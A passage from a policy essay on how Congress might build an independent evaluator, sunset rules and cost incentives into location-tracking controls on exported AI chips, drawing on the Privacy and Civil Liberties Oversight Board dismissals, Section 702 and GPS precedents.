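The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2020 report showed how little the call-records programme had achieved, was the kind of independent evaluator that a chip law might create. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). It had four members when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

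On 21 January a White House personnel official told two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Neither resigned, and the administration dismissed both. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that it also dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. Beth Williams was the only member left.

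LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant only to deny the Board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May, finding that the Board's independent design implied protection from dismissal even though the statute did not expressly provide it. On 1 July the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025) suspended his order during the government's appeal. It thought the government would probably win, because a president can normally dismiss officials of this rank unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

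The court then paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar firing at the Federal Trade Commission. The appeal had resumed by 17 November 2026. A lawyer for the two members told the judges that Congress had shown it wanted the Board to be independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

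Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, the Board will not regain a quorum unless the Senate confirms somebody else. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and under Walton's order he could have stayed only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he rejoined Williams, the Board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

The Board has still published work. In the October before the dismissals, while it had a quorum, it adopted a policy that lets its staff keep analysing and publishing as long as one member remains. Williams argued that this put the Board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum. On 2 April 2026, 18 days before Section 702 was due to expire, the Board released a staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only member.

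Supporters and critics of the surveillance read the report differently. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law blog at Reason, said the report made a strong case for renewal. The post noted that FBI searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that the staff worried that new rules were deterring proper searches. Senator Ron Wyden replied that the Board's only remaining member was a former Trump appointee and that nobody should "fall for" her report. Wyden (2026) also complained that it omitted a secret interpretation of the law, which the Board had covered in the classified part of its 2023 report.

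Wyden's criticism has some merit, but he also used the report's own figures, which showed that searches involving journalists and political or religious organisations had more than tripled in a year. The FBI refused to explain the increase. The staff could evidently still publish embarrassing figures. The clearest loss was disagreement among members. The 2020 report on call records included members' separate statements, which a Board with one member cannot produce.

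Businesses also had an interest in the Board's survival. The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework lets European personal data move to American companies, and LeBlanc told Just Security that the European Union's confidence in it relied substantially on the Board's independent reporting. That interest did not prevent the dismissals. An evaluator of chip controls might similarly reassure foreign buyers that the mechanisms contain no backdoor, but the buyers' need for reassurance would not protect the evaluator's members from dismissal.

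### An evaluator that is harder to disable

The Supreme Court has since made it harder for Congress to protect such a body. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. The reasoning probably covers other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in the government's name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

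Chief Justice John Roberts left an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026). A body that only studied chip controls and published its findings would have the best chance of fitting this exception. Congress would also have to state clearly that the president could not dismiss members without cause, which it had not done for the Oversight Board. But the body could not issue licences, fine companies or end the control itself. It is unclear whether it could force a company to hand over records, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power.

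Another protection is to require a board's approval before anyone can dismiss the evaluator. Congress adopted such a rule for the heads of the government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America. Trump dismissed six of the seven members of the board that had to approve, which made Voice of America's director harder to remove. His officials then tried to remove the director without the board's approval, and in November 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the removal, according to the conservative site RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026).

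The ruling concerned a lower-ranking official, and the judges relied on the president's power to dismiss the board members. The rule could therefore protect an evaluator's director and staff but not the board above them. The Supreme Court also left open how far Congress can restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officials.

Congress would therefore have to decide what happens when the evaluator cannot report. If a chip control could continue only after a board with a quorum had published its evaluation, a president could end the control by dismissing the board, and senators could end it by refusing to confirm members. If the control could end only after such an evaluation, it would stay in place for as long as the board lacked a quorum.

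The law could reduce this risk by giving the same duty to a second body, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It could also specify the figures that officials must publish. The intelligence agencies released their yearly surveillance statistics even when the Oversight Board had only one member, and Wyden used them to argue that the government had more than quadrupled its collection under the expired Section 215.

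For chips, the useful figures would come from inspections, and they are harder to obtain than they sound. Suppose 500,000 exported chips are supposed to report their location, and 5,000 stop reporting in a year. Inspectors check 500 of those at random and find that 10 have been diverted, which suggests about 100 among the 5,000. They must also check chips that report normally, because a smuggler may have faked the answers. If they check 500 of these and find nothing wrong, the true number could still be large:

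highest plausible share diverted ≈ 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6 per cent

The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.6 per cent, or almost 3,000 of the remaining 495,000 chips. Inspectors would have to check about 15,000 chips to bring that limit down to 100. An evaluator with a small budget could easily fail to show whether the control worked, and the sponsor could then treat the uncertainty as a reason to keep it.

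### Yearly decisions and the next generation

A yearly decision would make one official responsible for continuing the control, as Clinton's 1996 directive did for the GPS error. For chips, the Commerce secretary could publish a decision each December, along with the inspection figures and the cost to operators. If no decision appeared, the chip requirement would end, whereas the GPS error would have continued.

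Such decisions can become routine, as with the yearly renewals of the 1979 emergency over Iran. Congress could make routine renewal harder by setting a test in advance. For example, it could require the secretary to ask for a new vote if inspections find no diverted chips for two years in a row. But inspections would also find no diverted chips if the control deterred every smuggler, so a review of the evidence should come before the vote, and the control should not end automatically.

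A promise to leave the mechanism out of the next generation would work differently for chips than for satellites. The Pentagon could leave the deliberate error out of GPS III because it was buying the satellites. Nvidia designs AI chips mostly for private buyers, so the government would have to stop requiring the mechanism and trust Nvidia to leave it out. The promise would also mean little for Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia can offer for any future chip.

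Smugglers mainly want the newest chips. If the next generation had no control mechanism, most of the protection against smuggling would disappear within a few years, while owners of older chips would still be subject to the control. The promise therefore best suits a control that the government has already decided to end.

### Making the sponsor pay

The condition most closely linked with removal was that the control burdened whoever could end it. Congress cannot easily write that condition into a law, but it could come close by paying foreign operators each year to run the checks. The payments would appear in every annual budget, unlike the fixed sum Congress set aside for the wiretap law CALEA.

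It could also require federal agencies to use the same mechanism on their own AI chips. If the mechanism slowed the chips or created a security flaw, officials would experience the problem themselves, as American troops did with the deliberate GPS error. The agencies would probably ask for exemptions, and military users would have good reasons, since a location report could help an enemy find a data centre. Each exemption would weaken the incentive to fix or end the mechanism.

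### The case against easy removal

The strongest objection is that a control can end while the danger remains. Without its transition rule, the lapse of Section 702 would have stopped surveillance that even critics called useful. A lapse could do more lasting damage with chips. The government recovered quickly from the one-day lapse of Section 215 in 2015, but if a rule requiring a location mechanism lapsed for six months, chips exported during that time could operate without one for their whole working lives. The government could later ask operators to install software on those chips, but it could not add a circuit to them.

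Regular deadlines also help organised lobbies. With a three-year term, Nvidia, which led the lobbying against a chip measure in 2025, would know when to campaign again. Far more people would benefit from less smuggling, but few of them follow export law. Lobbying can also keep a control in place, because companies that sell monitoring services would campaign to renew it.

An expiry date can also reward companies that delay. Suppose it costs a chipmaker $30 million to add the mechanism, and the chipmaker loses $12 million in export profits each year it sells without it. With three years left, complying is cheaper, because waiting would cost $36 million. With two years left, waiting costs only $24 million. But the law might be renewed for another three years, with probability *p*, so the company should comply if:

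24 + 36*p* > 30

This is true whenever *p* is above one in six. Congress has renewed surveillance powers far more often than that. If chipmakers expected the same for location rules, few would gain by waiting. The objection is more serious for a control that everyone expects to lapse after a single short term.

These objections are weakest for a check that runs in software, because the government can restore it on most chips soon after a mistaken lapse. They are stronger for a circuit, because chips made during a lapse would permanently lack it. But owners would most need a guaranteed way out of a lock that can disable their chips. Congress could keep requiring such a lock in new chips until it repeals the requirement, while guaranteeing owners a permanent unlock on a fixed date. The guarantee would protect owners even if Congress never repealed the requirement, but smugglers could wait for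 that date, so it would have to fall after the chips had lost most of their value.
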